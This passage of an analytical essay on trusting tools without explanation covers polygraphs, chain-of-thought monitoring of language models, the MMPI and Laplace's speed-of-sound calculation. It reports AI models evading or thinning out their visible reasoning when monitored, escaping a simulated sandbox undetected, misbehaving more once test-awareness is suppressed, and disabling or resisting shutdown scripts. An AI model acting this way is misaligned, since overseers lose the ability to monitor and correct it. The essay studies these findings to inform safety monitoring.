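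The agency also needs its employees to believe in the polygraph, but its managers should not, which is awkward because both can read the same public report. The Council warns that overconfident officials may relax other precautions, such as regular reinvestigations of staff. Trained spies, whom the agency most wants to catch, may also be the least impressed by the polygraph, since the foreign service that trains them has every reason to explain what it can and can't do.

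An agency can thus keep using the polygraph to deter people and elicit admissions, as long as enough people believe in it. It can also treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, though the Council notes that it has no accurate follow-up test like those doctors often have after a screening test. But it can't treat a pass as evidence that it has no spies.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

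Many language models now write out their reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. AI companies use other models as *monitors* to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The obvious interpretation is that the text shows how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build models or datasets with chains of thought (244 of 1,000) also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the share was 16 of 42.

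Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what they relied on. They gave models questions together with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model gets the answer right only when it has the clue, it has presumably used the clue, and its reasoning ought to mention it. The reasoning usually didn't, and *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the results, describes the models as unfaithful most of the time and in many cases almost always.

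*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that this shows the reasoning to be false, arguing that the test demands too much because it assumes that one can turn everything a network computes into a step-by-step story. A text can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. This fairly defends the text as a partial account, but a doctor who asks why a model recommended a treatment wants to know about the influences that mattered, and the clue mattered enough to change the answer.

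*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defends monitoring on different grounds. It proposes thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a report. A person can add 7 and 8 without paper but needs paper to multiply two long numbers, and the figures on the paper are then part of the calculation. Similarly, if a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down the steps, a monitor that reads the text should find them there.

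METR tested this with clues that were harder to use. One of its 131 clues gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, the researchers first measured how often a model could work it out without writing anything. They paired the clues with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

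When a clue was too complex to use without written steps, the models nearly always wrote the steps down. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been mislabelled. All three original clues that METR replicated were simple enough for the models to use without written steps. The earlier failures therefore don't conflict with the scratchpad view, which doesn't imply that such clues will appear in the text.

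METR also built a monitor that saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of the honest ones. It did about as well with trivial clues, even though the models often didn't mention them. One likely reason is that the problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was suspicious. If so, the monitor's success depended partly on how much written work an honest answer required.

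These results come from artificial conditions. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them, which may also have made the models mention the clues more often. METR's later *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gave less clear support to the idea that harder tasks are easier to monitor. It found no very convincing link between how long a task takes people and how easy it is to monitor, though METR thinks limitations of its set-up are the likely cause. In the same tests, when the agent was GPT-5, access to its reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points.

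#### How much models can now do without writing

The scratchpad argument relies on a claim about a model's ability instead of its honesty, so it supports monitoring only for tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Which tasks those are changes with each new model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the readability of reasoning might depend on how companies currently train their models, and that training could erode it. For example, rewarding a model for outputs that look good may also affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

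The limit has since risen sharply. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures, reporting that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

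A separate estimate supports this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes over a wide range of tasks, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly every question correctly on ten of the benchmarks, and there were no tasks long enough to show where it would fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate would have been two and a half hours.

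Astra's ability also varies widely between tasks. It followed chains of ten lookups without error but solved only 15% of KenKen number puzzles. A figure for mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much of a harmful plan a model could work out silently. Readers of the estimate disagreed about how much silent planning would be dangerous. One thought that even a few minutes would be enough to settle on something dangerous, especially since a model can plan silently many times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would be too little for ambitious long-term plans if the monitors were good, but doubted that they would be.

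The change also affects METR's monitor, if I am right about the source of its success on trivial clues.

The monitor could treat a correct answer without a derivation as suspicious because the models needed written steps to solve such problems honestly. Once a model can solve them without writing out steps, its honest answers may lack a derivation too.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though 凤凰网科技 reports that they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested for such omissions only under explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often they happen in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored. Belief in a polygraph makes people disclose more, but agents' awareness of a monitor seems to leave it less to read.

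OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests that instruct the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign of models hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning. METR makes the same argument, but with a lower limit on how much reasoning those tasks can need.

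In November 2026, the Russian business magazine Инк described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed written steps, partly because they are more capable and partly because of design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, so the researchers treat such control as an indirect sign of risk.

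A company could fall back on monitoring what a model does instead of what it writes, but AISI's results for this approach are not reassuring either. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That is about 16% of all runs, because the model refused to try in 64% of them. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

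AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Flags are still useful when an engineer checks them against the model's actions, but a transcript with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence than it was in 2025. METR's three failures in 21,272 runs came from models that could do far less without writing out their reasoning. A company that wants to rely on a clean transcript from a newer model would first have to measure how much that model can do without writing.

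## Whether a tool can be trusted without knowing why it works

ROME reliably changes a model's answers, although nobody has fully explained why it works. Some philosophers and AI researchers think reliable performance on the task is all a user needs. Others reply that past success is evidence only about similar cases, so anyone who uses the tool on different cases needs a reason to expect the same result.

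### Adequacy for a purpose

Scientists often rely on computer models that they know are wrong in places. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that scientists should ask whether such a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and that it makes little sense to test whether it is true. A single success may be luck, so Parker also defines adequacy for a *type* of use. A model is adequate in this sense if a certain kind of user, following a certain method in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve their purpose with it. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method, will nearly always predict correctly whether the sea will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

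A model can be adequate for one purpose but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

A change in method can also make an adequate model inadequate. Suppose a weather station's thermometers read 2 degrees too low, and the forecasting model adds 2 degrees too much. The forecasts come out right until someone replaces the thermometers with accurate ones. A forecaster who knew only that past forecasts had been right would see no reason to object to the replacement.

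Explanations therefore still matter on Parker's view. A model that predicts the spread of radioactive material is needed before a nuclear accident happens, so scientists test it on other materials in other places. If the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good test results are only weak evidence that the model will work there. But knowing that hills matter more than the colour of the soil requires some idea of how the model works. Good performance is enough to justify trust when people can test the tool directly on the use they care about, and the dispute is about cases where they can't.

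Jacqueline Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to point out that the people who produce data are often not the people who use them, which in practice can make adequacy for purpose a poor standard of evaluation. Lie probes may have the same problem. A developer who releases a probe can't test it for every use that others will find for it, and those users may not know which prompts the developer tested it on.

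### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position on tools for studying AI. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but this is no longer its main aim. It recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a *North Star*, such as finding out whether a model is secretly scheming. Since the models that matter most don't exist yet, researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that should show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

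The team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't say how a given reconstruction error would affect someone using an SAE. It learned far more from tasks such as the test on harmful requests.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction they associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

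This use of steering relies heavily on an interpretation. If the direction represents only the suspicion of being tested, the 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. But the direction may also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour that the researchers then measured. DeepMind's team doubts that this explains the result, but says that researchers need to check for it. One check would be to subtract the same direction in conversations that the model already takes to be real. There is no suspicion to remove there, so if misbehaviour still rises, the direction must have some other effect.

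In another of the team's examples of a simple method, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation was enough to fix Gemini's behaviour, but the fix did not work reliably on models that may have had a different reason for resisting.

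#### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Researchers who keep improving a tool's score on a proxy task may fit the tool to the quirks of that task. For example, DeepMind's team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could get an excellent score on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that progress on their proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and to replace the proxy if that happens.

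A critic objected in 2026 that this advice doesn't say how anyone would notice, who should check or when. The objection is fair, because the problem isn't visible in the score itself. Keeping a different task in reserve and testing on it only occasionally would partly help. If a detector's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on the main task while falling from 0.78 to 0.70 on the reserve task, the team has probably been fitting the main task. But if both tasks consist of instructed lies, both scores can be misleading for the same reason.

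A proxy can also fail because the models change, even if no one optimises for it. This happened with METR's tests of written reasoning. To decide when to repeat a test, researchers need some idea of what its success depended on, so the pragmatic approach needs at least a rough explanation here too.

Another objection is that constantly asking how research will pay off discourages the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. This disagreement is about how to find explanations, and a user who must decide now whether to rely on a probe can't wait for the disagreement to be settled.

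### A test built by prediction alone

Psychologists have much longer experience with tools built without an explanation of why they work. In the early 1940s, Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley of the University of Minnesota developed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements. To build its depression scale, they compared the answers of depressed patients with those of people without a psychiatric diagnosis, many of them visitors to the university's hospital. They selected statements that the groups answered differently, whether or not anyone could say why.

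Picking items this way can make a useless scale look accurate. Suppose none of 500 statements is related to depression, and researchers compare 50 patients with 50 other people. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 statements will still appear to separate the groups. If people answer each statement independently of the others, a scale made of those 25 will have an AUROC of about 0.95 on the same 100 people and 0.5 on anyone else. Hathaway and McKinley knew about this danger and tried their scales on new patients.

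Testing on new patients from the same clinics guards against chance results, but not against differences between populations. The original comparison group was almost entirely white and from Minnesota. By the 1980s, ordinary Americans tended to score above that group's average on many scales, and the 1989 revision used a new comparison group of 2,600 people from several states. The revision also dropped dated statements, including one about enjoying drop-the-handkerchief, a children's game. Answers to a statement like that can be predictive only among people who know the game.

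The scales were also less specific than their names suggested. Patients with other diagnoses often scored high on the schizophrenia scale, for example, so a high score was a poor reason to diagnose schizophrenia. Psychologists increasingly called the scales by number and collected evidence about what people with particular patterns of scores were like. This let them keep the questionnaire after abandoning its original interpretation, but it took decades of new studies. Later comparisons of questionnaires found no consistent advantage in choosing items for their predictive power over writing them to fit a definition of the trait.

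The MMPI's history partly supports both sides. Its developers built a useful test without knowing why its items worked, but they couldn't tell from the original results which populations would need new norms or which diagnoses the scales would confuse.

### The speed of sound

If going beyond the tested cases requires some explanation, it would help to know how much of that explanation has to be true. In a famous physics calculation, a scientist got the right answer despite being wrong about what heat is.

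The speed of sound in a gas is $u = \sqrt{dp/d\rho}$, where $p$ is the pressure and $\rho$ the density. Isaac Newton in effect assumed that the temperature stays constant as a sound wave squeezes the air. Pressure then rises in proportion to density, and the speed is $\sqrt{p/\rho}$. For air at 0°C and normal pressure, this gives

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{101{,}325}{1.293}} \approx 280 \text{ metres per second},$$

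but the true speed is about 331. Newton also noticed that the formula gave too low a figure. As Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, recounts, Newton proposed that solid particles take up a tenth of the distance through air and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised the calculated speed from 979 to 1,088 feet per second, and Newton suggested that water vapour might account for the rest of the gap to the measured 1,142.

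By 1802, Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the real reason. Squeezing air warms it, and in a sound wave this happens too fast for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. Laplace thought of heat as a fluid called *caloric*, some of which was hidden in the air until compression released it. The corrected formula multiplies Newton's speed by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air $\gamma$ is about 1.40, so the speed is $280 \times 1.183 \approx 331$.

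#### The derivation without the fluid

Finn derives the same formula without caloric. Let $v$ be the volume of a unit mass of gas, and write the heat that enters during a small change as

$$dQ = A\,dv + B\,dp.$$

The gas law is $pv = RT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $R$ a constant. At constant pressure, warming the gas by $dT$ expands it by $R\,dT/p$, so the specific heat is $C_p = AR/p$. At constant volume, the same warming raises the pressure by $R\,dT/v$, so $C_v = BR/v$. If no heat enters or leaves, $dQ = 0$, and substituting for $A$ and $B$ gives

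$$C_p\,p\,dv + C_v\,v\,dp = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dp}{p} = -\frac{C_p}{C_v}\,\frac{dv}{v} = \gamma\,\frac{d\rho}{\rho}.$$

The last step substitutes $\rho = 1/v$, which gives $dp/d\rho = \gamma p/\rho$ and $u = \sqrt{\gamma p/\rho}$. The derivation requires the gas law and the assumption that heat has no time to escape. It works whether heat is a fluid or the motion of molecules.

#### Where the fluid did matter

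To get a speed from the formula, Laplace also needed a value for $\gamma$, and at first used the caloric theory to find one.

| Year | Source of the ratio | Ratio | Error in the calculated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | Measurements of heat in air, interpreted with a caloric theory | 1.5 | 2.4% too high |
| 1822 | The same measurements and a different caloric theory | 1.6 | About 6% too high |
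| 1823 | A direct measurement of the ratio | 1.3748 | 1.1% too low |

In 1813, François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard reported that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat per unit of volume. Laplace took this as a measure of how much caloric the air contained, and divided 0.36 by 0.24 to get 1.5. But the measurement was wrong, and the heat should also have risen by 36%. With the correct figure, Laplace's calculation would have given 0.36/0.36 = 1, and therefore Newton's original speed. The good result of 1816 depended on a false theory and a faulty measurement whose errors offset each other. Finn adds that this was not pure coincidence, since Laplace had tailored the theory to the available data.

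The 1823 calculation used a ratio that Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and a colleague had measured directly, so it hardly depended on any theory of heat. Laplace still treated the new ratio as support for caloric. Combined with caloric theory, the ratio implied that Delaroche and Bérard should have found about 25% more heat, close to the 24% they had wrongly reported.

A good match doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is right. In 1830, John Herapath put an extra $\sqrt{2}$ under the square root in Newton's formula for the speed of sound, for reasons unrelated to Laplace's, and got closer to the measured speed than Laplace had. His result was closer because $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, is nearer the true ratio of specific heats than Laplace's value of 1.3748.

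To correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound reliably in gases other than air, an engineer needs to know that the correction comes from trapped heat, but doesn't need a correct account of what heat is. Suppose an engineer knows only that multiplying Newton's figure by 1.183 gives the right speed in air. The rule also works for oxygen and nitrogen, whose ratios of specific heats are almost the same as air's. For helium at 0°C, Newton's formula gives about 753 metres per second and the rule gives 891, but the true speed is about 973, because helium's ratio is 1.67. An engineer who knew about the trapped heat would have measured helium's ratio first and got the right answer, even while believing that heat is a fluid.

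### Which assumptions earn the success

Philosophers still argue about caloric because it bears on whether successful theories are likely to be true. Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many successful theories had turned out to be false. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Stathis Psillos's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the reply he and Philip Kitcher developed in the 1990s. They argue that a theory's success supports only the parts that contributed to it, and that these parts tend to survive when scientists replace the theory. In Psillos's view, the claim that heat is a material substance was not one of these parts, because Laplace's derivation of the speed of sound doesn't depend on it.

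Psillos counts an assumption as essential to a prediction if the prediction follows with it but not without it, and no reasonable alternative was available to replace it. Someone judging a tool can apply the same idea by trying to derive the expected result from a weaker claim than the refuted one. If that succeeds, the refutation gives no reason to doubt the result. For example, the derivation of ROME's formula doesn't depend on where the model stores the fact.

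Hasok Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. For the speed of sound, Psillos is right about the formula, but the 1816 figure did depend on caloric, because Laplace used assumptions about the fluid to turn the measurements into a ratio.

A derivation written after a tool is developed may leave out assumptions that affected the published numbers. Suppose the developers of a lie probe removed 200 of the 1,000 lies in their test because the probe gave them low scores, which by their theory meant that the model believed what it was saying. If the probe catches 720 of the remaining 800, they will report a catch rate of 90%. If the theory is false and the 200 were real lies that the probe missed, the true rate is 72%. The probe's formula would not show this, so one has to look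 at how the developers chose their data.

Chang also argues that the survival of part of a theory doesn't show that the part is true. Similarly, a component may survive in every later version of a tool only because nobody has tried leaving it out.

#### Judging without hindsight

Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that the useless parts of a theory are easy to identify once its successor has arrived. People who want to know which parts of *current* theories to trust need a criterion they can apply in advance, and leading scientists have judged this badly. Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat phenomena without a fluid. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must exist in some material medium. Later physicists explained the same phenomena without the fluid or the medium.

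In Stanford's examples, Lavoisier and Maxwell both thought an assumption was indispensable when it wasn't. Someone who makes that mistake about a tool will discard it too readily when its interpretation fails. It is more dangerous to think an assumption makes no difference when the tool's success depends on it, and the examples don't show how often people do that. They do show that an inventor's opinion about what a tool needs is weak evidence. People judging a tool can often test what it needs by experiment, for instance by removing the component that embodies the assumption.

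Psillos answers that one can work out what made a theory successful before asking which parts survived. Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, agrees that Psillos's criterion requires no hindsight, but argues that Psillos never applies it to the historical cases. In discussing theories of light, Psillos seems to infer that an assumption was essential from the fact that later scientists kept it. People can make the same mistake with a tool if they assume its success depended on the claims nobody has refuted yet, since those claims may simply not have been tested.

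Peter Vickers (2016) argues in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* that to answer a historical objection, one needs to show only that a particular false assumption wasn't responsible for the success, which doesn't require knowing which assumptions were. He gives the example of someone who believes that a lift is overloaded by exactly 50 kilograms and correctly predicts that it won't move. The prediction needs only the weaker claim that the lift is overloaded, which follows from that belief, so its success is no evidence for the exact figure. We can see this without weighing the passengers, so at least in simple cases it takes no hindsight. Critics have offered historical cases where they think this test fails, including the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease.

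An assumption that is unnecessary for one prediction may be necessary for another. Suppose the lift is 80 kilograms over its limit. A person who believes it is 50 kilograms over will correctly predict that it won't move, then ask a passenger weighing 60 kilograms to get out, and wrongly expect it to start. The first prediction required only that the lift was over its limit, but the second depended on the amount.

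The same holds for a lie probe. A team that wants to extend its results from instructed lies to unprompted ones needs to know more than that the probe responds to something that usually accompanies instructed lies, but it may not need to know that the probe reads beliefs. It might be enough to know that the signal doesn't depend on an instruction to lie and also occurs in unprompted lies.
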